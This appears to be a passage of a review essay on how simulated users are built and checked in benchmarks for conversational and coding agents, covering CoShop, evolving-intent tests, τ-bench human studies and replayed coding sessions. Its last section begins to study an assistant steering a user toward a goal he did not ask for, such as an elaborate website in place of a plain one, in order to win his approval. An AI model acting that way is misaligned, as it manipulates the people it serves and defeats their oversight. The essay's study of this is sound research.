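Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, CoShop, with 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper corresponds to a real customer, and the target item is that customer's most recent purchase or the latest item they rated at least four stars out of five. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalog, and writes a report on five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences formed by then. *Team accuracy* is how often the shopper picks the target.

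To decide which features a shopper can talk about, the researchers compare her past purchases with the catalog:

*s* = log₂(share of the catalog with the target's value / share of her purchases with that value)

A score below −1 makes the feature a search feature, a score from −1 to 1 makes it an experience feature, and a score above 1 makes it a credence feature. If 10% of the catalog is black but 40% of her purchases were, *s* is −2, so she can tell the agent that she wants black. With the same catalog, if 10% of her purchases were black, *s* is 0 and she has to see examples first. If 2.5% were, *s* is 2 and she needs an explanation.

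This is a rough guide to what people can say. A customer who has never bought puff sleeves may still know exactly what they are. Under these rules, all 100 book readers need a paragraph of explanation before they can prefer a particular author. The sweater study shows that people differ in what they can answer, but it doesn't test the formula's splits.

In one published run, which allowed ten turns instead of five, the target is a black cotton dress that has a frilled collar and puff sleeves and costs at most $40. The shopper opens by asking for a simple A-line dress with no hood and no pockets. The agent, GPT-5.2, replies with eight questions before looking at the catalog. Those about occasion and color bring out her preferences on three search features: formality, pattern and color family. Those about fabric and budget can't bring out anything, because fabric is a credence feature for this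 shopper and price is an experience feature, so she can't name a budget until the agent has shown her something with a price. Later the agent shows two rounds of dresses with detailed descriptions, which bring out many more preferences, and it finds the target on the last turn.

In the best-known result, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start to 27.6% with these shoppers. Saracay and colleagues also ran a middle condition, which helps show where the fall happens. In this condition, every feature is a search feature and the shopper can answer any question about her preferences.

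| Claude Sonnet 4.6, team accuracy (%) | All preferences given at the start | Shopper can answer any question | Shopper needs examples and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 98 | 70 | 37 |
| Films | 92 | 51 | 35 |
| Books | 93 | 33 | 11 |
| Average | 94.3 | 51.3 | 27.6 |

About 43 of the 67 points are lost even when the shopper has no trouble answering. Part of the reason may be that she states at most five preferences per turn, so in five turns an agent can hear about 25 beyond her opening request, while a shopper has on average about 37 for clothes and 88 for films. The remaining 24-point loss reflects the difference between asking what someone wants and helping them decide. That loss doesn't appear everywhere, since GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b both scored somewhat higher on films with the more difficult shoppers.

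The agents relied heavily on questions, which could bring out only about 6 of the 37 clothing preferences. GPT-5.2 often used them to confirm what it had already been told. When a shopper wanted a plain black T-shirt and then mentioned a floral design, it asked eight times in one message whether she was "still set on" something, from the crew neck to the price. The median number of explanations was zero for all five models, even though their instructions described the three situations a user might be in and recommended a brief explanation for one of them. The same instructions told the agents to keep messages short, but the simulator counted an explanation only if it was at least a paragraph long, so an agent that followed its instructions closely would have had trouble bringing out any credence feature.

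The shopper's ignorance also made her worse at judging the report. GPT-5.2 included the target item of clothing in its five recommendations 65% of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56% of the time. When the researchers gave her complete descriptions and all her preferences, she chose the target more often than the agents had ranked it first. Saracay and colleagues connect this to scalable oversight, since an agent that teaches its user makes her better at checking its work.

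Counting only exact matches may understate how well the shoppers did. On a looser measure, based on shared features and overall similarity, the clothes that shoppers chose with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87 out of 100, while a random pick from 500 items that matched the opening request scored 68. Many shoppers who missed the target therefore ended up with something much like it, and a real shopper might have been just as happy.

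Errors in the simulator account for some of the failures too. A language model decides which features each question concerns. In a check of 50 questions, it agreed with human annotators on 74%, and when it decided that a question concerned no feature, they agreed only 59% of the time. So the shopper sometimes fails to answer a question she could have answered. Saracay and colleagues tried a version in which agents had to name the features themselves, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy dropped from 36% to 6% because it invented feature names. They conclude that misread questions aren't the main cause of failure. But the new version replaced misreadings with invented feature names, so it doesn't show how much the misreadings lowered accuracy.

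CoPref also assumes that one example or explanation is always enough. The researchers point out that this makes their simulated shoppers easier to help than real ones.

### A script that ends at a known problem

The simulated writers and shoppers never take anything back. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, they do. The researchers describe what the user wants at turn *t* as

*I*ₜ = (*f*ₜ, *C*ₜ, *C*ₜʳᵉᵛ, *y*ₜ)

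where *f*ₜ is the task, *C*ₜ the conditions that apply to it, *C*ₜʳᵉᵛ the conditions the user has mentioned so far, and *y*ₜ the correct answer. Three kinds of change can occur:

- In a *reveal*, the user mentions another condition. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York adds that she is vegan.
- In a *revision*, the user replaces a condition. New York becomes Brooklyn.
- In a *switch*, the user moves to a related task and keeps some of the conditions. Having found a restaurant, she wants to book a table.

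The last turn is an existing benchmark problem, and the researchers invent the earlier turns. To create a revision, a language model invents a wrong value for one condition, and the user states the wrong value first and the right one later. To create a switch, the model invents an earlier task that would naturally lead to the real one. The researchers can then use the benchmark's own automatic check on the final answer.

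For example, a user of a bank's database asks for a list of customers, then writes, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The agent must now count the customers while keeping the conditions from earlier turns, which limit them to women born before 1950 who live in the district of Sokolov. If its query omits the birth year, it returns the wrong number and the whole conversation counts as a failure.

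The main experiment has six changes, two of each kind, over seven turns. It uses 200 school math problems (GSM8K), 100 database questions (BIRD-SQL), 100 web research questions (BrowseComp+) and 50 software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). For five of the nine models, the table compares accuracy when the user gives the whole problem at once with accuracy after the evolving conversation.

| Accuracy (%), whole problem → evolving | Math | Databases | Web research | Software repair |
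|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

Gemini's two-point drop amounts to one of the 50 repair tasks. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero, but agents could make only 100 tool calls per turn, and the researchers report that several, including GPT-5.1, used all of them. Fewer than 4% of calls went to running tests or applying edits, and the rest went to searching and reading files. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 hit the limit even more readily, so the researchers doubled it for them, and DeepSeek's score then didn't drop. The zeros therefore mostly reflect agents running out of calls, and are weak evidence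 of whether the agents understood what the user now wanted.

The kind of change matters a great deal. On math problems, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% after two reveals, 97.0% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. Revisions are the closest of the three to a change of mind, and they lowered the math score by only two points. Software repair scores were slightly higher after revisions (90%) than with the whole problem given at once (86%). Reveals generally lowered scores little, but in web research they lowered GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%.

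Part of the loss remains even when a model is told exactly what the user currently wants. One database test added a complete and correct summary of the user's current request to every message after the first. With two switches, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still short of its 80% on the original questions. The old conversation itself seems to distract the model.

Revisions may also be easier to handle here than in real conversations, because the user announces them. The default messages come from templates with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that", and each revision replaces one value with another. A real user may instead describe the next feature in a way that contradicts the last one, without mentioning the change. The default messages also don't depend on what the agent said. For example, the user switches from Manhattan to Brooklyn at the scheduled point whether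 or not the agent found a good restaurant in Manhattan.

The researchers mention some of these limits. Their simulated users have much the same style and make only one kind of change per turn. The check is exact only for the last answer, a limit the researchers accept to keep grading automatic and cheap.

### What stays fixed in all three

| Design | What the user can't or doesn't say at first | What brings it out | Planted endpoint | What can't happen |
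|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoverLLM (the tree) | Specific intents low in the tree | A draft that satisfies the intent, or a question that names it | The leaves of the tree, taken from a finished work | The user adopts an intent that isn't on the tree, or drops one |
| CoShop | Her preferences on most features | A question, example or explanation, depending on the feature | An item that a real customer bought or rated highly | The shopper comes to prefer a different item |
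| Evolving intent | Later conditions, corrections and tasks | The script, at fixed turns | The original benchmark problem | The agent's work changes what the user asks for |

All three relax the assumption that users can state their goal from the start. The simulated writers in the tree and the shoppers in CoShop have latent intentions they don't yet know, and the scripted users in the evolving conversations reach their goal indirectly, withholding and revising intentions along the way. But in each case the goal exists before the first message.

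Saracay and colleagues write that their shoppers *construct* preferences, which is true in the sense that the shoppers become aware of them during the conversation. However, each preference comes from the target item. The shopper ends up wanting the same neckline whether the agent shows a collared dress or a round-necked one first, so by the order test described earlier, she doesn't construct her preferences.

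These tests are still more useful than the older ones for some purposes, because they can reveal an agent that never shows drafts, never explains anything, or keeps following an outdated request. But no choice of examples could determine what these simulated users end up wanting, so the tests can't detect an agent whose examples have that effect on real people.

### Requirements that respond to progress, and users who move the goalposts

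Two later projects make simulated users behave more like demanding people. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) pairs existing programming tasks with user profiles, such as a student who needs explanations or a shop owner who can't install software, and each profile adds requirements to the task. For example, a first-time contributor to a software project asks for help with a bug, then wants the fix kept separate from other changes in the workspace, and then wants an explanation of the bug and how the fix works.

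The simulated user introduces requirements based on the agent's responses, not on a timetable. A control program checks each response against the current requirement. If the response falls short, the user explains what is missing. If it passes, the user can raise the next requirement. An agent succeeds only if it passes the original task's tests and meets every added requirement within its budget. GPT-6 Astra had the best result on the public version's 100 tasks, at 48%.

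This score partly reflects task selection. The researchers looked for tasks that a reference model, GPT-6 Luna, could solve in their original form but not with the simulated user added, so the benchmark contains few easy cases.

The agent's progress affects when the simulated user reveals each requirement, but not what the requirement is. Wang and colleagues fix the wording, trigger and acceptance criteria beforehand, and the simulated user can't add grading conditions. A student who asks for an explanation after receiving the fix would have asked for one whatever the fix looked like. The user's intentions are therefore withheld until triggered. The researchers also say that the benchmark measures explicit expectations, and that whether people would be satisfied needs separate validation.

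Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, change the user's behavior instead of the requirements. Most simulated users are language models trained to be helpful assistants, and they are unusually patient and explicit customers. Phan and colleagues trained two small models to play the user. They used human conversations and the private notes that Jin and colleagues had collected from chatbot users, so that the models write down a private thought before each message. They also listed 13 habits of real users and rewarded the models for showing them convincingly in customer-service conversations. The habits include hiding how they will judge the answer, refusing to clarify, and gradually changing what would satisfy them.

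Scores depend heavily on how cooperative the user is. On τ-bench, the same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people and in 82.4 to 84.4% when a leading commercial model played the customer. With simulators that researchers had built for this role, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real people.

Of these simulated customers, the one who moves the goalposts is the most like a person whose wants change in response to the work. But Phan and colleagues tie these habits to the facts of each scenario. For example, a customer can withhold only information that the scenario gives her, and an impossible request must conflict with a stated company policy. When Phan and colleagues use the finished simulator to train agents, the reward measures performance on the assigned task, and the definition of success stays the same even if the customer keeps asking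 for more.

### Scoring a simulator with no endpoint

Every design so far includes an endpoint because the grader needs something to compare the work with. Whether a simulator could work without an endpoint depends on what the grader would compare the work with instead.

A designer could plant a rule *g*(*h*) that determines the user's goal from the conversation *h*, instead of a fixed goal *g*. In the recipe example, whether the user wanted old versions kept depended on which example the agent showed her. The designer could write both reactions into the simulator, and the agent's choice of example would determine which one occurs. The grader would then compare the finished site with *g*(*h*). In the three main designs above, *g*(*h*) is the same for every conversation.

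Kim and colleagues' notation would need only a small change to allow this. Suppose that "cat" and "dog" both sit below "pet", and that adopting one deletes the other. The user would then end up wanting a poem about whichever animal the assistant showed first. An assistant could earn full marks with either poem, and the grading could remain automatic.

But the fixed endpoint also limits how much reward an agent can earn. The tree reward gives a point for each newly discovered intent, and the tree is finite. If new wants could appear without limit, an agent could keep earning points by making its user want more and more things, whether or not she was better off. It could also steer her toward wants that are easy to satisfy, a danger discussed in a later section. A fixed set of requirements also lets designers check that a solution exists, as Wang and colleagues do. Wants that form during the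 conversation might contradict each other, and then no agent could satisfy them all.

The hardest part is knowing which rule to plant. Nobody has measured how often a cluttered page turns people against keeping old versions. Designers could estimate this by running the order test on real people, then have the simulator draw its reactions at random in the same proportions. Without that evidence, a planted rule is as much a guess as a planted answer, and probably harder to get right.

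Some scores depend only on what the user currently wants. In the evolving conversations about math, GPT-5.1 was asked after each turn what the user wanted at that point, and its answer was compared with the script. It was right 96% of the time in conversations with two revisions and 82% in those with two switches. The same check would work if nobody knew in advance where the conversation was going, as long as the simulator kept an explicit record of the user's wants. The check measures whether the agent keeps track of what the user wants, but an agent could pass it and still build a bad website.

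CoShop also suggests a way to judge the result. Its catalog records the features of every item, so a program could find the item that best matches the shopper's final preferences and score her choice by how close it comes. This method depends on having a finite catalog, so it wouldn't work for a task like essay writing, where nobody can list all the possible results.

If the simulator has no rule and no record of the user's wants, the agent's work can be judged only by opinion. A language model could play an open-minded client and state at the end whether it is pleased, or a coach could read the client's private thoughts for signs of disappointment. Phan and colleagues already do something similar in training, turning simulated thoughts into notes on how the agent could have served the user better. But the quality of such a verdict would depend on how closely the simulator resembles a real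 client, and the τ-bench comparison suggests that an ordinary assistant model playing the client would be too easy to please.

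## Checking simulated users against real people

Researchers can measure how far a simulated user differs from a person by giving people the same role. Two studies did this in early 2026 with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the first section. Each kept the benchmark's scoring, used one agent throughout, and replaced the simulated customer with paid participants.

### People in the simulator's place

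Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in nine groups, most of about 40 people. The agent was GPT-4o. Before the study, the team ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks.

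With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. With the simulated customer it averaged 50%, a figure that follows from how the team picked the tasks. The two averages are close, but they hide larger errors in opposite directions. On the tasks that the agent never solved with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On the tasks it solved three times in five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The team summarizes the mismatch as a calibration error:

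error = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · |human success rateᵢ − simulated success rateᵢ|

where *i* runs over the six levels and *w*ᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For US participants the error was 15.1 percentage points.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the team sorted them. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks at the 0% level were probably solvable with the simulated customer too. Luck explains the gap on the moderate tasks less well, though each level has only three tasks. GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, so rerunning the tasks at the 60% level would more likely have raised their rate than lowered it.

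Comparisons between groups of participants don't depend on the sorting. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English and with 39.4% of Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% for the white participants and 33.4% for the Black participants. The simulated customer also matched the Black participants less closely, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the white participants. Differences between the countries were small and not statistically significant.

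Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with some of them. It succeeded less often with four smaller models that other researchers had trained to imitate people. The team attributes the lower rates to these models' trouble following complicated instructions, because they didn't behave more like people in other respects.

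To compare behavior, the team counted features such as polite phrases in each set of conversations. If a feature occurs at rate *M* with a model and *H* with people, the match is

100 × 2 · min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a match score of about 48, where 100 would mean identical rates. An index from 0 to 100 averages such scores with measures of how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings agreed. The best model scored 76.0 on this index, while groups of participants compared with each other scored 92.7.

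The differences in behavior help explain why agents do better with simulated customers. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers tended to give a full name, an email address and an order number at once, so the agent seldom had to work out who it was dealing with. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while GPT-4o politely suggested trying another way.

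Simple changes to the simulator's instructions had mixed effects. The Sim2Real team added their findings to one model's instructions and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated customer to be less polite, the calibration error fell for Black American, Indian and Kenyan participants and rose for white American and Nigerian ones. Testers can't apply a standard correction, because the size and direction of the error varied with the agent, the task and the people.

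The Sim2Real participants also rated each conversation afterwards, and their ratings often disagreed with the answer key. Of the conversations that τ-bench scored 0, they called 70.6% successful. Of those it scored 1, they called 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The score was therefore a poor guide to whether participants thought the task had gone well, even though they were working from the planted goal. Possible reasons are that the key may exclude other acceptable outcomes, that participants can't see the database and may not notice a wrong refund, and that some tasks contain mistakes, which earlier audits found.

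### What a borrowed goal can test

In both studies, the researchers told the participants what to want. One participant in *Lost in Simulation* might play a shopper who has won the lottery and wants the most expensive version of everything in the order, as long as the shoes stay the same size. Another might play a shopper whose card can't cover an order and who first asks to split the payment. If the shop refuses, they want to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch everything to the cheapest versions, and as a last resort to cancel the whole order. The researchers also told participants to complete every request and make up nothing beyond what they had read.

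Participants began with a specific, stable goal because the researchers had given them one. The studies can therefore show whether a simulated customer acts like a person with that goal, but not whether real shoppers arrive with four plans ranked by preference or think of the second only after the agent refuses the first.

Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and the customer alone for 40.0%. With people, those figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. They attributed the extra human errors to ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance. But under a planted goal, any departure from the instructions counts as the customer's mistake, so a participant who misreads "cheapest desk lamp" would produce the same wrong order as one who hears about a slightly better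 lamp and decides to buy it.

Role-play can also make people look worse than they are. Someone returning their own water bottle doesn't have to remember a paragraph of instructions about it, and is unlikely to forget that they wanted the larger size. Real customers may therefore make fewer of the slips that participants made. They may also change their minds more often than the instructions allowed. Neither study can show how large these effects are, because that would require people who bring their own errands to the agent.

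### Replaying recorded sessions

Saved coding sessions contain tasks that people really wanted done. To replay one, researchers give a new agent the session's opening request and the code as it stood at the time, and build a simulated user from the recording to continue the conversation.

Sending the recorded messages to a new agent doesn't work, because the user wrote each one in response to something the first agent did. For example, "Don't commit that yet" makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything.

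In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the recorded messages but let their timing vary. They started with 11,260 sessions, about half from SWE-chat, and used 109. The rest lacked something they needed, such as a recoverable copy of the code, a clear goal or a result they could check on their own machines. For each remaining session, a language model inferred from the recording what led the user to send each message. During the replay, the simulator checks the new agent's work after every turn and sends a message only when the conditions for it are met. It keeps to the original user's requests and their order.

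The team matched 52 recorded conversations with replays by three different agents, which gave 156 pairs, and four annotators guessed which user in a pair was real. They picked the simulated user 46% of the time, which the team couldn't distinguish from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulated messages look natural, though much of their content came from a real person. The team also measured the weighted share of the user's original requests that came up again in the replay, which was between 0.71 and 0.74 for the seven agents they tested. Some of the missing requests may have been unnecessary because the new agent had already done the work.

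*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) instead models why the user sent each message. Language models use the recording to draft, review and revise a list of the user's wants. Each want has criteria for satisfying it and may have conditions that led the user to raise or drop it. After each of the new agent's turns, the simulator judges the work against the criteria, checks which conditions now hold, and writes a message in the user's style.

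One recorded user asked for a small change to a command-line tool, so that a command would print its help text when someone typed an argument without a flag. When the agent began editing, the user told it to create a separate branch of the code first. The user then had another agent review the change. The reviewer approved it and suggested adding a short hint to explain why the help text appeared, and the user asked for the hint if it was a small change.

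The model of this user includes four things the user wants. The simulated user asks for the help text in its opening request, can ask for the branch at any time, asks for a review once the change works, and asks for the hint only if a reviewer suggests it. In one replay, the new agent's change also printed the help text when a flag was present, so the simulated user asked it to fix that. The agent then reviewed its own work without suggesting a hint, and the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay, the same agent's review did suggest a message, and the simulated user asked for it.

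This comes closer than the earlier simulators to the rule in the previous section, where the agent's actions help determine what the user ends up wanting. But in a replay, recorded wants either appear or don't, and new ones can't form. Also, in the 89 sessions the team used, 137 of the 230 conditions required only that the agent finish something else first, such as a feature before its tests. Only six of the 491 wants had a condition for dropping them, which fits the low rates of reversal in the studies of real users.

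### How well the replays match the recordings

Kim, Wu and Kim compared their simulator with three others on those 89 sessions (65 from *SWE-Together* and 24 from a newer release of SWE-chat). One of the three followed the SWE-Together method. Another, based on the SWE-Interact benchmark, played a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time. The simplest received the user's wants and criteria, with an instruction to reply as the user.

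In one test, each simulator wrote the next reply at every point in the recorded conversations, and a language model rated how similar it was to the real reply. SWE-WhatIf scored 53.2 out of 100 and the SWE-Together simulator 51.3. These scores are modest, since 53.2 is about 3.1 on the rating model's original scale of 1 to 5. When the team paraphrased the sessions and merged some messages, the two simulators scored about the same.

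Another test checked whether the simulators respond to what a new agent does. The team listed everything that each real user had objected to, then ran one agent that repeated those actions and one that avoided them. With a good simulated user, the careful agent should generally come out ahead. With SWE-WhatIf, it came out ahead on 52 tasks, behind on 23 and tied on 14, a win rate of 66.3% if ties count as half a win. With the other three simulators, its win rate was 51 to 56%, not reliably better than chance.

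The team also had a language model look for mistakes in the replays. The table shows the share of replays with at least one mistake of each kind.

| Simulator | Asked for something before the real user did | Asked for work the real user never wanted | Let the agent carry on where the real user stepped in | Left out a request that still applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants and criteria only | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
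| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

A simulator that is given everything the user wants, with no conditions on when to raise each item, tends to reveal it all early. Following a script largely prevents this, but the SWE-Together simulator had no suitable message when the new agent did something unforeseen, and it usually told the agent to continue. SWE-WhatIf mostly avoids this problem, but it still asked for something too early in a third of replays.

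All four columns compare the simulated user with the recording, which matters most for requests that the real user never made. Many of these requests were probably errors, such as asking the agent to run the same checks again. But if a simulated user noticed something in the new agent's work and sensibly asked for a change, that would count as an error too.

### Rankings that depend on when users raise their wants

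Kim, Wu and Kim then used their simulator to rank five models as coding agents on 58 of the tasks. Their score takes account of how much the user had to write. If *s* is the percentage of goals the agent met, and *n*_real and *n*_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request, then

score = *s* × (*n*_real + 1) / (*n*_sim + 1)

Suppose the real user sent five messages and the agent meets 60% of the goals. If the simulated user needs to send only two, the score is 60 × 6/3 = 120. If it sends eight, the score is 60 × 6/9 = 40.

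The models' ranking changed with how users developed their wants. In 23 tasks, at least one want came up only in a particular situation, such as a failed test or a reviewer's suggestion. The team also separated tasks whose opening request stated more than two criteria from those with briefer requests. The table gives each model's rank.

| Model | All tasks (58) | No wants that depend on a situation (35) | Some wants that depend on a situation (23) | Detailed request (26) | Brief request (32) |
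|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-6 Sol ranked first when what users wanted didn't depend on the situation, and fourth when some of it did. When the opening request was detailed, all five models met about the same number of goals, but the GPT models needed fewer messages from the user. When it was brief, the Claude models met more goals. Benchmarks could therefore favor different models depending on whether everything is stated upfront or requests arise during the work.

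The evidence for any particular ranking is weak, because each model did each task only once and the groups are small. Over all tasks, Sonnet 5.5 scored 78.0 and GPT-6 Sol scored 77.2. The team notes that their overall ranking agrees well with Agent Arena, a public ranking based on real users' coding sessions. Only one of the ten pairs of models is in a different order. The ranking from *SWE-Together* has two such pairs, so the team's ranking is closer to Agent Arena by only one pair.

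The team also let 16 developers replay their own sessions. Each developer predicted how three agents would rank, read up to three turns of replay with each agent without knowing which was which, and ranked them again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and 10 had a new favorite. Twelve concluded a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session.

Three agents can be ranked in six orders, so a random ranking would differ from the predicted one five times out of six. Among 16 people, random rankings would produce about 13 changed rankings and 11 new favorites, close to what happened. Either developers can't predict which agent will suit them, or three turns are too few to judge by. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so the changes don't show that the later rankings were better.

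The participants' opinions of their own simulators are more informative, since they are best placed to judge them. Thirteen of the 16 agreed that their simulator asked for things and reacted to the agent as they would. They marked 49% of its messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly so and 13% as unlike them. Three complained that it kept insisting on a point they would have let go.

### Ten deliberate defects

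Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, asked whether the usual quality checks would catch a bad simulator. They built user profiles from recorded sessions in which people made things like apps, games and design assets with an agent. They replayed each session normally, then replayed it with the same agent and a deliberate defect in the simulated user. There were ten defects:

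- favoring one agent and excusing its mistakes
- staying dissatisfied whatever the new agent does, because the real user was dissatisfied with the old one
- approving broken work
- stopping too early
- stating all the requirements in the first two messages
- pursuing a different goal
- forgetting the user's firm requirements
- writing in a different style
- debugging the code for the agent
- switching to another language

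The team tested three existing sets of measures, counting a defect as detected if at least one measure in the set reliably fell. Measures adapted from SimulatorArena and from *SWE-Together* each detected six of the ten defects, and those from the VISTA toolkit detected five. All three sets missed favoritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

The team tested VISTA by comparing groups of normal replays with groups in which every simulated user approved broken work. The VISTA measure that best separated them scored the defective groups higher than the normal ones about 99% of the time. A developer who used it to select good simulated conversations would end up with users who are far too easy to please.

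The team's own set of measures caught all ten defects. It compares the resulting ranking of agents with a reference ranking, the overall pattern of messages with that of real users, and each replay with its own recording. But the same team designed the defects, which makes the perfect result less impressive. The measures are also much better at detecting a defect across a group of sessions than at identifying which sessions it affected. When simulated users stated their requirements too early, normal replays scored higher than defective ones in every comparison between groups of 100 sessions, but in only 53% of comparisons between single replays, where chance would give 50%.

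*Front-loading* means that a simulated user states early what the real user asked for only later. In one recorded session, someone setting up a voice assistant asked for a female voice and accepted the agent's choice, a Colombian voice called Salomé. Three messages later, after some problems with that voice, the user asked for a Mexican one and slightly faster speech. In the replay, the new agent mentioned that it could offer Colombian or other regional voices, and the simulated user immediately asked for a particular Mexican voice, 15 to 20% faster than normal. The team's ordinary simulator did this without any deliberately introduced defect.

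The simulator turned what this report calls a revised intention into a withheld one. The real user had accepted the Colombian voice and might have kept it if it had worked well. The simulated user started with the outcome of a trial that never took place in its own conversation, so the new agent got credit for delivering the final choice without having to help the user reach it. In another session, the real user named a housing website HomeZoo in the third message and asked for deployment much later. The simulated user gave the name, the technical design and the deployment plan in its first answer.

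### Goals reconstructed in hindsight

Front-loading is partly a problem of timing, and conditions like those in *SWE-WhatIf* can reduce it. A harder problem is that researchers reconstruct the user's goal from a finished session, so the reconstructed goal includes everything the original agent contributed.

In another session, for example, a user working on a voice assistant asked for accurate speech models that could run without a graphics card. The agent chose faster-whisper and Kokoro-82M. When a language model later wrote the user's profile, it listed both as requirements. A new agent that picked equally good alternatives could then lose credit for ignoring a wish the user never expressed. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues point out this error themselves.

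Kim, Wu and Kim try to prevent such errors. Their instructions allow a criterion to require a particular approach only if the user asked for it or explicitly accepted it when the agent used it. A reviewing model also looks for criteria that would penalize equally good solutions. This would probably have caught the error with the speech models. But a user who says "fine" to the first workable suggestion has explicitly accepted it, even though they might have accepted another just as readily.

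A case from the defects study shows how hard this is to judge. A beginner wanted to start a YouTube channel using free AI tools and asked the agent to find a subject in demand. The real user rejected the agent's first idea and then liked "Alternate History and Future Worlds." In the replay, the simulated user also rejected the first idea, but then chose a channel about digital mysteries. This counts as a major departure from the user's goal under the study's measure, but the replay got full marks on the measures from VISTA and *SWE-Together*.

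I think the older measures are closer to the truth here. The opening message contained no subject, and the real user chose alternate history after an agent proposed it. Different suggestions could easily have led the same person to another subject. If so, the choice was a constructed intention, and a simulator that insisted on alternate history would be less faithful to the user. We can't tell from the recording, because it shows only one set of suggestions.

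Defining a user's wants in hindsight also hides changes of mind. If a user refines what they want without learning anything new, Kim, Wu and Kim's instructions call for a single want, with criteria that match the final version. The simulated user then judges early drafts by a standard that the real user adopted later. If the person with the recipe website first asks for short ingredient lists, then halfway through decides she prefers long ones with substitutes, her simulated counterpart would be dissatisfied with short lists from the start.

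The scoring is more rigid than the simulator. Kim, Wu and Kim score success using a list of goals that is separate from their model of what the user wants. One language model writes the list from the recording, and another checks the finished work against it. In the command-line case, the simulated user asks for the hint only if a reviewer suggests it. If the list includes the hint, an agent whose reviewer never mentions one loses credit for leaving it out, even though its user had no reason to ask for it.

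*SWE-Together* has a related problem. The team scored the recorded code against their own criteria, and only 73 of 93 solutions passed. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as explaining a change or answering a follow-up question. Some users must have asked those questions because of something the first agent wrote, but every later agent has to answer them to earn full marks.

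What users have at the end of a session isn't always what they wanted, either. Kim, Wu and Kim assume that users accepted anything they didn't object to, but concede that some may have stopped before getting what they wanted. The *ThoughtTrace* participants described earlier often didn't voice their dissatisfaction.

These problems don't make replays worse than invented goals. Someone really wanted that help text, and a developer fixing a bug usually knows what a fix would look like, so hindsight probably does little harm in sessions like these. But sessions where people work out what they want along the way are the least likely to pass the filters and become tests. Wu and colleagues kept fewer than 1% of their sessions, and say that their method works best when goals are clear and covers little ambiguous, open-ended work.

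Researchers could measure the problem by going back to the 16 developers who made the recordings. The developers said whether the simulated messages sounded like them, which mostly tests the imitation. They could also have marked each want in the model as one they had before the session or one that came from the agent's work. Then they could have read the new agent's results and written down what they would have asked for next. Wants that appear only in these new answers are ones a replay can't produce. Some of the answers would be biased toward the original result, because the developers would remember how the first session ended.

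## When the assistant helps form the goal it is judged by

If the beginner who settled on a YouTube channel about alternate history later says they love it, the agent may have proposed a subject that suited them all along. Or its proposal may have changed their idea of a good subject, and their approval would be the same either way.

### Two ways to earn approval

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop asks an assistant for a plain one-page website with opening hours, prices and a phone number. The assistant instead shows him an elaborate site with online booking, customer accounts, a blog and animated photographs. He now prefers the elaborate one.

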